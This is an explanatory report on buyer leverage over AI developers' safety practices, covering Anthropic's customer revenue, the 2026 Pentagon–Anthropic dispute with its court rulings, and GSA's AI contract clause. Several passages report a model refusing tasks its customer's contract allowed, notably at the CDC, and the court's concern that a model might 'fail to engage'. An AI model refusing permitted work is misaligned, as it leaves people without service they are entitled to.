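# Enterprise and government buyers as leverage over AI developers' safety practices

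## How a buyer can influence an AI developer

Buyer leverage is a customer's ability to change a supplier's behaviour by deciding what to buy, from whom and on what terms. In AI, the most important suppliers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their large customers include enterprise buyers, which are companies and other big organisations that pay for AI models or for products built on them. They also include governments and public bodies, whose buying is called public procurement and follows special rules on competition, eligibility and contract terms.

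The idea of using purchases to influence AI is several years old. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* urged the Biden administration and Congress to update federal procurement standards so that any AI tool the government used would be trustworthy. Its concern was flaws in the tools themselves, such as inaccurate facial recognition and biased crime-risk scores. A harder question is whether buyers can change how a developer tests its models, guards them, and decides when to release them.

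### Who buys, and by which route

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed details about its customers in the prospectus (S-1) it had to publish in October 2026 before listing its shares. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. Sacra, an investment research firm, reported that the 11,900 together paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. That averages about $2.2 million each, but spending is very uneven. According to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, though none accounted for more than 10%. Government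 agencies supply less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Enterprise and government buyers get access to a developer's model in three ways. Some buy directly from the developer and pay a subscription or, more often, a fee for each token (a fragment of text) the model reads or writes. These direct customers can take their demands to the developer's own sales staff and lawyers.

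Others buy access to Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. This route carried 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. It is convenient for the buyer, but the intermediary has its own interests, since the same three companies are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and rivals. They may also have more leverage than any customer. If the three together carry 48% of revenue, at least one of them carries 16% or more, well above the share of the largest single customer.

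The remaining route is through companies that build software on a developer's model. A firm may license a customer-service system or legal research tool built on a frontier model, yet have no contract with the model's developer and may not have chosen the model. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warned customers to expect Claude in more of the platforms they already use. To influence the developer, these buyers have to press the software maker for a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers.

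### Four tools

The bluntest tool is the purchasing gate, a condition a supplier must meet before the buyer will deal with it. The US government shut Anthropic out this way in February 2026, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. A gate need not concern safety. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) linked the dispute to the administration's push for "unbiased AI" in procurement and warned sellers that they could lose market opportunities if they didn't follow the federal rules.

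A buyer that is willing to deal can still bargain over a contract term. One example is the indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims by third parties. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, observed that AI suppliers had resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, which suggests that customers can win terms when their hesitation costs the supplier money. (Suppliers push the other way with liability caps, which limit what they must pay if something goes wrong.)

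Buyers can also demand assurance, meaning evidence that a supplier does what it claims, such as an audit report, a certificate or a test result. The reliability of this evidence depends heavily on who produces it. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum meant to ensure that agencies buy trustworthy and unbiased AI. Hickok (2026) objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves.

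Finally, a buyer can switch to another vendor. Some of Anthropic's customers seem to have done this in the third quarter of 2026, when its growth slowed to 45% over three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to users' dislike of several recent Claude models, problems over data retention and a strong rival model from OpenAI. This is one commentator's interpretation, and he mentions seasonal effects as another possible cause. The complaints he lists are all about what customers get from the product, not how Anthropic trains or secures its models.

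In principle, a buyer can easily change vendors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that consumption fees from enterprise customers made up about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and that many contracts let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. To discourage this, Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. A buyer that takes the discount gives up part of its leverage for the length of the deal.

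### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues made their remark about indemnities as part of a wider argument published in January 2025. They want policymakers to take four market mechanisms as seriously as regulation: insurance, auditing, procurement and investor due diligence. Each gives a company a financial reason to behave more safely, and enforcement is built in because the financial consequences depend on the company's conduct. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

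The paper diagnoses a market failure in which companies that want to use AI cannot measure its risks, so they neither price those risks properly nor reduce them, and some hold back from buying. Its evidence on procurement is mostly by analogy. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, sets standards that foreign suppliers must also meet to win its contracts. Walmart and Apple shape their suppliers' working conditions and environmental practices. NASA's strict reliability rules in the Apollo years pushed contractors towards advances that later spread through civilian industry. The paper also cites the US Food and Drug Administration's fast track for medical devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An AI supplier that met preset risk benchmarks could similarly enter new contracts more easily. The paper acknowledges that heavy requirements keep smaller suppliers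 out.

These analogies overstate an AI buyer's leverage. NASA paid for Apollo hardware that would hardly have existed without it, and the Pentagon is the main customer for much of what it buys. No customer is that important to a frontier AI developer, and Anthropic earns almost nothing from government by comparison.

What would buyers need in order to act? For Tomei and colleagues the answer is information in a standard form. A developer knows far more about its models than its customers do, and the paper sets out the effect on risk aversion in a formula:

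λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here, I is the gap in knowledge between the two sides, λ₀ is how much a fully informed party would dislike risk, and s is that party's sensitivity to the gap. Ignorance makes people too cautious if s is positive and reckless if it is negative. The formula is an illustration that the paper does not fit to data, but a badly informed buyer may indeed err either way, by refusing a sound supplier or signing with a careless one. The proposed remedy is for every developer to disclose the same things in the same way, simply enough for a non-specialist to compare. These disclosures could include how a developer acquires its data, how it intends its models to behave, and how it tests them against deliberate attack.

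### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Better information helps only buyers who have a reason to use it, which depends on the kind of safety involved. Deployment safety is how safely a model behaves when the buyer uses it, such as whether a coding assistant deletes the wrong files or a chatbot leaks a client's records. Development safety is how safely the developer trains, tests, secures and internally uses its models, regardless of who buys them. An example is Anthropic's decision, which The Indian Express found in the prospectus, to delay training a powerful new model over security concerns.

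Another formula in *AI Governance through Markets* makes the difference plain. It gives the value of an AI project to a company as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the return the company expects, σ(X) the spread of possible returns around that figure, and λ the company's dislike of uncertainty. Take an invented project with an expected return of $10 million, a spread of $4 million and a λ of 0.5. Its risk-adjusted value is $8 million. If an independent test of the model's behaviour let the company cut the spread to $2 million, the value would rise to $9 million, so the company should pay up to $1 million for the test. Now suppose the developer offers proof that no thief could steal the model from its servers. The harm from such a theft would fall mainly on strangers. Neither E(X) nor σ(X) moves much, and the company should pay next to nothing. Tomei and colleagues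 note that E(X) covers private returns and leaves out effects on others unless somebody deliberately adds them. Standard disclosures would not change that.

The two overlap somewhat. A model that ignores its instructions during the developer's internal tests may also do so when a customer uses it, so some work on development safety benefits the buyer directly. Buyers also suffer when a developer gets into trouble. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company complied by switching the models off for every customer. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cited a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service. But the article advised buyers to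 ask vendors about their own dependencies and treat AI procurement as a matter of resilience. Lining up a second supplier protects the buyer more cheaply than campaigning to reform the first, and it does not change the developer's practices.

### When a developer gives way

A simple condition ties these pieces together. A developer that cares only about money will accept a buyer's demand when

R × Δp × s > C

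R is the developer's annual revenue from the buyer or buyers making the demand. Δp is the probability that they leave if the developer refuses, minus the probability that they leave anyway. s now stands for the share of the lost revenue that the developer cannot replace by selling to somebody else. C is the cost of complying over the same year, including staff time, delay and any business lost as a result.

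A hypothetical buyer that spends $50 million a year on Claude would be spending more than twenty times the average among Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's run rate at $81 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, not an audited annual figure. The buyer would account for about 0.06% of that revenue, and a hundred such buyers would account for about 6.2%.

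Suppose, again with invented figures, that a refusal raises the chance of departure by 20 percentage points and that the developer could replace half of the lost revenue. With a single buyer, the developer's expected loss from refusing is $50 million × 0.2 × 0.5, or $5 million, which might cover an outside audit or a certificate. With a hundred buyers it is $500 million, provided they all make the same demand and the developer believes them. Even that would not be enough to secure much delay. Anthropic's run rate is $6.75 billion a month, so if postponing a new model by some weeks cost the company a tenth of one month's revenue, it would lose $675 million, more than it would expect to lose by refusing, and the hundred buyers would fail.

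The sales route changes R. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculated that cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar they handled for Anthropic in 2025, which would leave $42 million of the buyer's $50 million at stake. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explained that Anthropic books the whole dollar of a cloud sale as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own cut of about 20 cents on sales through Microsoft, so the same purchase can look five times larger in Anthropic's accounts than in OpenAI's.

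The term s is the hardest to estimate. While a developer is short of computing power, it can give a departing customer's capacity to the next in the queue, so s is close to zero. Anthropic has been growing so fast that a single departure is hard to notice. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* reported that milestone in April 2026, which implies that the run rate rose by about $7 billion a month from then until October. The hundred invented buyers together are worth about three weeks of that growth. If demand weakens, s rises towards one, because the developer still has to pay for its computing power. Anews reported commitments of about $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, so its customers may have more leverage in a year or two than they have now.

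C varies even more than s. A certificate costs a developer little, but slowing down research would cost Anthropic far more than any customer's budget. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, it believes it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow down unless the industry does.

The condition leaves out several factors. One is reputation, because a respected buyer's public refusal can unsettle other buyers who never made a demand. Anthropic warned investors of this risk after its dispute with the government, saying that official attitudes could damage its relations with commercial customers, even though the government's own purchases are tiny. Precedent can lead a developer to refuse a cheap request because a hundred more would follow, or to grant an expensive one because it can then offer the same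 safeguard to everybody. C is also lower when the developer expects a law to require the same measure soon, because complying now only brings the expense forward.

The condition also assumes that the developer's leaders care only about profit, which may not be true. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." If he means it, Anthropic will sometimes accept safety costs that no customer has asked it to bear. It should also turn down customers who want a model sooner, or with fewer safeguards, even when agreeing would be more profitable.

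## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a buyer that demanded fewer restrictions

Amodei made that promise after months of political pressure. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When the company refused, the government tried to shut it out. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, whereas advocates of buyer leverage usually imagine a customer who asks for more safety. The dispute still tests how far a very large buyer can push a frontier developer, and two lawsuits have made much of the evidence public.

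### The contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, in March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

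Anthropic's rules on what customers may do with its model were looser for the Pentagon than for commercial customers. The Pentagon could use the model for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

These limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model already running on the department's systems. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a model may refuse a request that the customer's contract allows. This happened in 2025 to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that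 the agency was unhappy with the result.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term that allowed the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, turned the demand into a general rule by ordering staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. (The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drawn up a standard AI clause of its own.)

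Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, traded draft contract language from December until early March. During the negotiations, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security.

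On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

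The formal determination came on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI for the department's classified networks. The court's order mentions this deal only in passing, citing press reports of a memo Amodei had sent to his staff. He wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, so his verdict is weak evidence of how well the terms work.

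OpenAI probably also had to accept "any lawful use", because Hegseth's January order required the provision in every AI contract. If so, the agreement's protections depend heavily on what the law already forbids and what the safety layer adds. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

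### Who should set the limits?

The department's main argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a software supplier should have no veto. Michael also raised a practical concern, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The department's concern grew when an Anthropic executive asked another vendor about Claude's role in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports, which Anthropic placed in the court record, identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

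This argument is serious because voters can't remove a company's executives, and a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. But it is weaker against these two limits than against limits in general, because Anthropic had stated both from the start, and a military that knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy something else for the job.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It opposed autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The department could check this claim about the product, because it and its contractors test each new model before using it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the law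 ought to be, and an AI developer has no special authority to make it. A seller can still decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, though it could have just ended the contract and hired another company. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It contested the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in the Northern District of California. The department made the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded company can challenge this kind of order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

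The laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 covers acts by "any person", and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026, five months after she had temporarily blocked the government's actions. She held that § 3252 targets covert acts and hacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The evidence against Anthropic was thin. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but the department later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.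 The department had also broken its own rules, because the required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The department conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling limits how the government may punish a supplier, but she stressed that the department remained free to choose its AI vendor.

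The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. In April it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" broadly. Anthropic said in a later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but wrote that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

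MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his practical concern that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". He noted that Claude had already refused tasks for government users. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in California were at the CDC. They came from the commercial model, so they are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

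Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, she relied on the common rule that a catch-all phrase at the end of a list in a statute takes its meaning from the items before it. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she argued, it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could brand any contractor a security threat for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. The analysis applies her warning to ordinary software companies, which might now count as supply-chain risks because they can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

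Her objection is hard to answer because every software company arranges and controls what its product does, so the majority's definition excludes almost nobody. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The difference in wording partly explains why Anthropic could win under one law and lose under the other. The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin concluded that the department was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of safety advocacy. The courts disagreed about procedure too, and the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough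 that Anthropic could contest its exclusion afterwards.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and the § 4713 designation remained in force.

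### How the ban reaches contractors

The designation in effect works as a flow-down clause, extending the government's own boycott of Anthropic to its contractors. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from department systems, and told them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The prohibition relies on FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in federal contracts that bars a contractor from providing or using a prohibited product "as part of the performance of the contract". Once the department identifies Anthropic as a prohibited source, contractors have to find out where they use Claude and may have to certify that none of that use supports their defence work.

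It is unclear whether a contractor falls under the clause if it uses Claude only in its accounting system, or licenses another company's software with Claude built in, because these uses may not count as part of performing a defence contract. The National Law Review analysis predicted that some contractors would avoid the problem by dropping Anthropic altogether, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not require that. The ruling also does not bar other federal agencies from buying Claude.

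Customers reacted quickly. In the weeks before Lin first intervened, more than a hundred enterprise customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defence work at the Food and Drug Administration.

### What the lost business cost

The direct loss was small. The contract's ceiling of $200 million over two years comes to at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion revenue run rate Anthropic stated in February 2026. By the end of October the run rate had grown by an average of more than $100 million a day to $81 billion, and the same $100 million a year would have been about 0.12% of it.

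The contractors matter more. Anthropic told the California court that if all the restrictions took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It has since said that the blacklisting cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic has a reason to estimate its losses generously, since it is suing over them. But even a loss of $3 billion, for example, would be only about 9% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that it reported for the first nine months of the year.

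Anthropic's run rate rose almost sixfold even though the § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. While demand was this strong, the company could afford to lose defence work. Its growth does not prove that the ban was harmless, because Anthropic might have grown even faster without it, and Lin blocked the broadest restrictions after only four weeks.

The department gained a lot through ordinary bargaining, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before the dispute became public. The threats that followed achieved much less. The department used powers that no private buyer has, including a presidential order, a security designation and control over thousands of contractors' supply chains, but Anthropic still kept both limits. This was partly because its objection was not mainly financial. Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which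 our company was founded". In terms of the earlier condition, C was very high and s was low.

The government also needed Anthropic more than it admitted. It called Anthropic's product an unacceptable risk but gave itself six months to replace it. By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

These events do not show whether a buyer could make a developer's research safer. The dispute was about what a customer may do with a finished model, and the department did not demand any change to how Anthropic secures its models or decides when to release them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect training, because a developer that wants Pentagon contracts now has a reason to build fewer refusals into the models it sells to the department. On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic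 put into effect a revised safety policy that, for the company's own reasons, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

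## The US government's standard AI contract clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause meant for all its AI contracts. The draft resembled the Pentagon's demand. GSA revised it on 17 June and issued a final text on 28 September, which took effect on 19 October as clause 552.239-7001.

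GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms it has negotiated in advance. In August 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, making them available to federal, state and local governments at lower prices, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A supplier in the catalogue can't easily turn down a new standard clause. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) explains that suppliers get 60 days to accept such a change, that officials rarely grant exceptions, and that GSA can decline to extend the contract of a supplier that refuses.

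### From the first draft to the final text

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies". The clause also overrode any conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Baker Botts concluded in *GSA's New AI Clause* that these provisions overrode vendors' safety policies.

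The ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer would have had to remove a separate filter that blocked certain requests, but might have been able to keep refusals trained into the model. The wording is unclear on this, because a trained refusal can also carry out a developer's policy. An agency and a supplier could also agree to revise the licence and the ban for a particular order.

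The law firm Holland & Knight compared the first two versions of the clause in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), and Mondaq (2026) compared the last two. The June draft narrowed the clause from AI in general to large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts.

| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
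| Scope | AI systems supplied or used under the contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common products or incidental uses | LLM is a material feature of the purchase and directly receives or produces government data |
| Usage rights | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower licence | Licence to use the LLM |
| Refusals by the model | Banned if based on discretionary policies | Ban probably dropped with the broad licence | Probably no ban |
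| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for LLMs from US-incorporated companies | Preference for US systems; supplier discloses changes made for foreign governments |
| Flow-down | Supplier answers for every provider of the AI | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, for confirmed or suspected incidents | 72 hours, including incidents at third parties | 72 hours, if the incident affects the LLM and may affect government data |
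| Testing | Government may run its own tests at any time | Right kept | Right kept |
| Termination | Supplier may owe reasonable decommissioning costs, without a cap | Costs capped; supplier gets notice and time to fix the fault | Costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA dropped the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" from the final clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reported in June that GSA had retreated from it, and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the final version simply as a licence to use the LLM. GSA probably dropped the ban on refusals too, because it was in the same paragraph of the March draft as the licence, and detailed accounts of the final clause by Legal 500, FedScoop and MeriTalk do not mention the ban.

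The final clause still overrides a supplier's own terms where the two conflict. But it lacks the broad licence, so a developer's usage restrictions are less likely to conflict with it. An agency can demand wider rights in its own contracts, as the Pentagon does.

### How the clause works for one purchase

Suppose an agency places a $2 million order through GSA for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, which a software company built on a frontier developer's model. The clause applies if an LLM is a "material feature" of the system and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. The chatbot meets both tests. If the company used an LLM only to prepare its own invoices, the clause would automatically drop out of the contract. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with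 built-in AI, whereas the June draft had exempted an LLM embedded in a common product such as a word processor.

The software company is the contractor, so it is responsible to the agency. It must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must pass the relevant duties down to those that handle government data while they design, develop, deploy or run the model. If the agency's questions go to the developer's servers, the developer should have those duties. It may not have them if another company runs the model and the developer never handles the data.

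Most of the duties protect the agency's information. Nobody may use government data to train or improve a model without authorisation. The contractor must keep government data separate from other customers' data, and must generally store it on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud security. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the data and any version of the model customised for the agency, unless the agency directs otherwise.

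The contractor must also notify the agency within 72 hours of learning of a material violation of the clause or discovering a security incident that may affect government data. For a security incident, it must then send daily updates until the problem is resolved. If a thief copied the developer's model without touching any government data, that theft alone would probably not trigger the notice.

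Some chatbots work as agents, carrying out several steps, such as searching records, before they answer. These systems must give the agency a summary of the steps they record. MeriTalk reports that the summary must be available through the user interface, if there is one, and through an audit trail that the agency's software can read. An official could use it to find which record led to a wrong answer. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so the summary may not explain why the model made a particular choice.

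The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before replacing the model. If the developer retires the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the news. The agency can suspend use of the LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed its performance problems.

If the agency ends the order because the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, the contractor can owe the cost of taking the system out of service, capped at 25% of the order, or $500,000 here. The software company would owe this money and would need its own contract with the developer to recover any of it. Suspension is a stronger sanction if the agency pays by usage, because the payments stop too.

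### Duties that reach the model itself

A few terms also cover how the developer builds the model. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The purpose, though, is to give the agency a better product. A software company that licenses a finished model has little control over how the developer trained it, so "reasonable efforts" may only require the company to choose the model carefully.

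A supplier must disclose whether anyone, including the developer, has modified the LLM at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. That could include changes that made the model safer in order to satisfy European AI law. The clause requires only disclosure, but an agency might view such changes with suspicion.

The requirement closest to development safety is that the contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that reduces the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. Developers often sell the same model to many customers, so a change that one federal contractor reports may affect all of them. But the government may learn of the change only after it has happened. It can stop using the model, but this duty gives it no power to make the developer restore the safeguards.

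The right to test is potentially broad. The government may assess the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. An agency could use this right to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, although that is not its obvious purpose. The March draft let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy would make it harder for a supplier to prepare a model for the test, but also harder to dispute a bad result. The draft also confined testing to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Such tests would come too late to influence the decision to release a model, and they would miss any model a developer uses only internally.

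Neither the March draft nor the final clause, as these accounts describe it, requires a developer to test a model before release, protect its weights from theft or control how the model is used inside the company. The clause does a lot to improve deployment safety, but it affects development safety only where a problem shows up in the product the agency buys.

### Who changed the text

Suppliers won the first concession within two weeks. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reported that on 19 March GSA extended the comment period at industry's request and left the clause out of the next catalogue update. In April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, supported the aim of protecting government data but called the clause too broad.

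The June draft addressed several of these complaints. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence, better protection of suppliers' intellectual property and a more flexible approach to foreign ownership. It still found the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' weights for others to use. FedScoop quoted a similar objection from Nvidia: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely adopts that principle. It also exempts fully open models from the flow-down of foreign-control rules, but not models for which only the weights are published.

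Civil-liberties groups were more concerned about political control. In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reported that the December 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI carried out part of that order by requiring LLMs to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". GSA's June draft turned these "unbiased AI principles" into detailed duties and prohibited suppliers from introducing partisan bias through training data or later adjustments to the model.

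The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in a joint letter. The final text replaced most of these duties with the requirement for reasonable efforts. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that suppliers must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new text left less room for "political weaponization", but warned that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

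One change, the final clause's definition of "government usage context", closely resembles a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University. At a public session in July, she suggested deciding which usage records deserve protection based on whether a record exists because the government used the AI, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether several individually harmless records could reveal this together.

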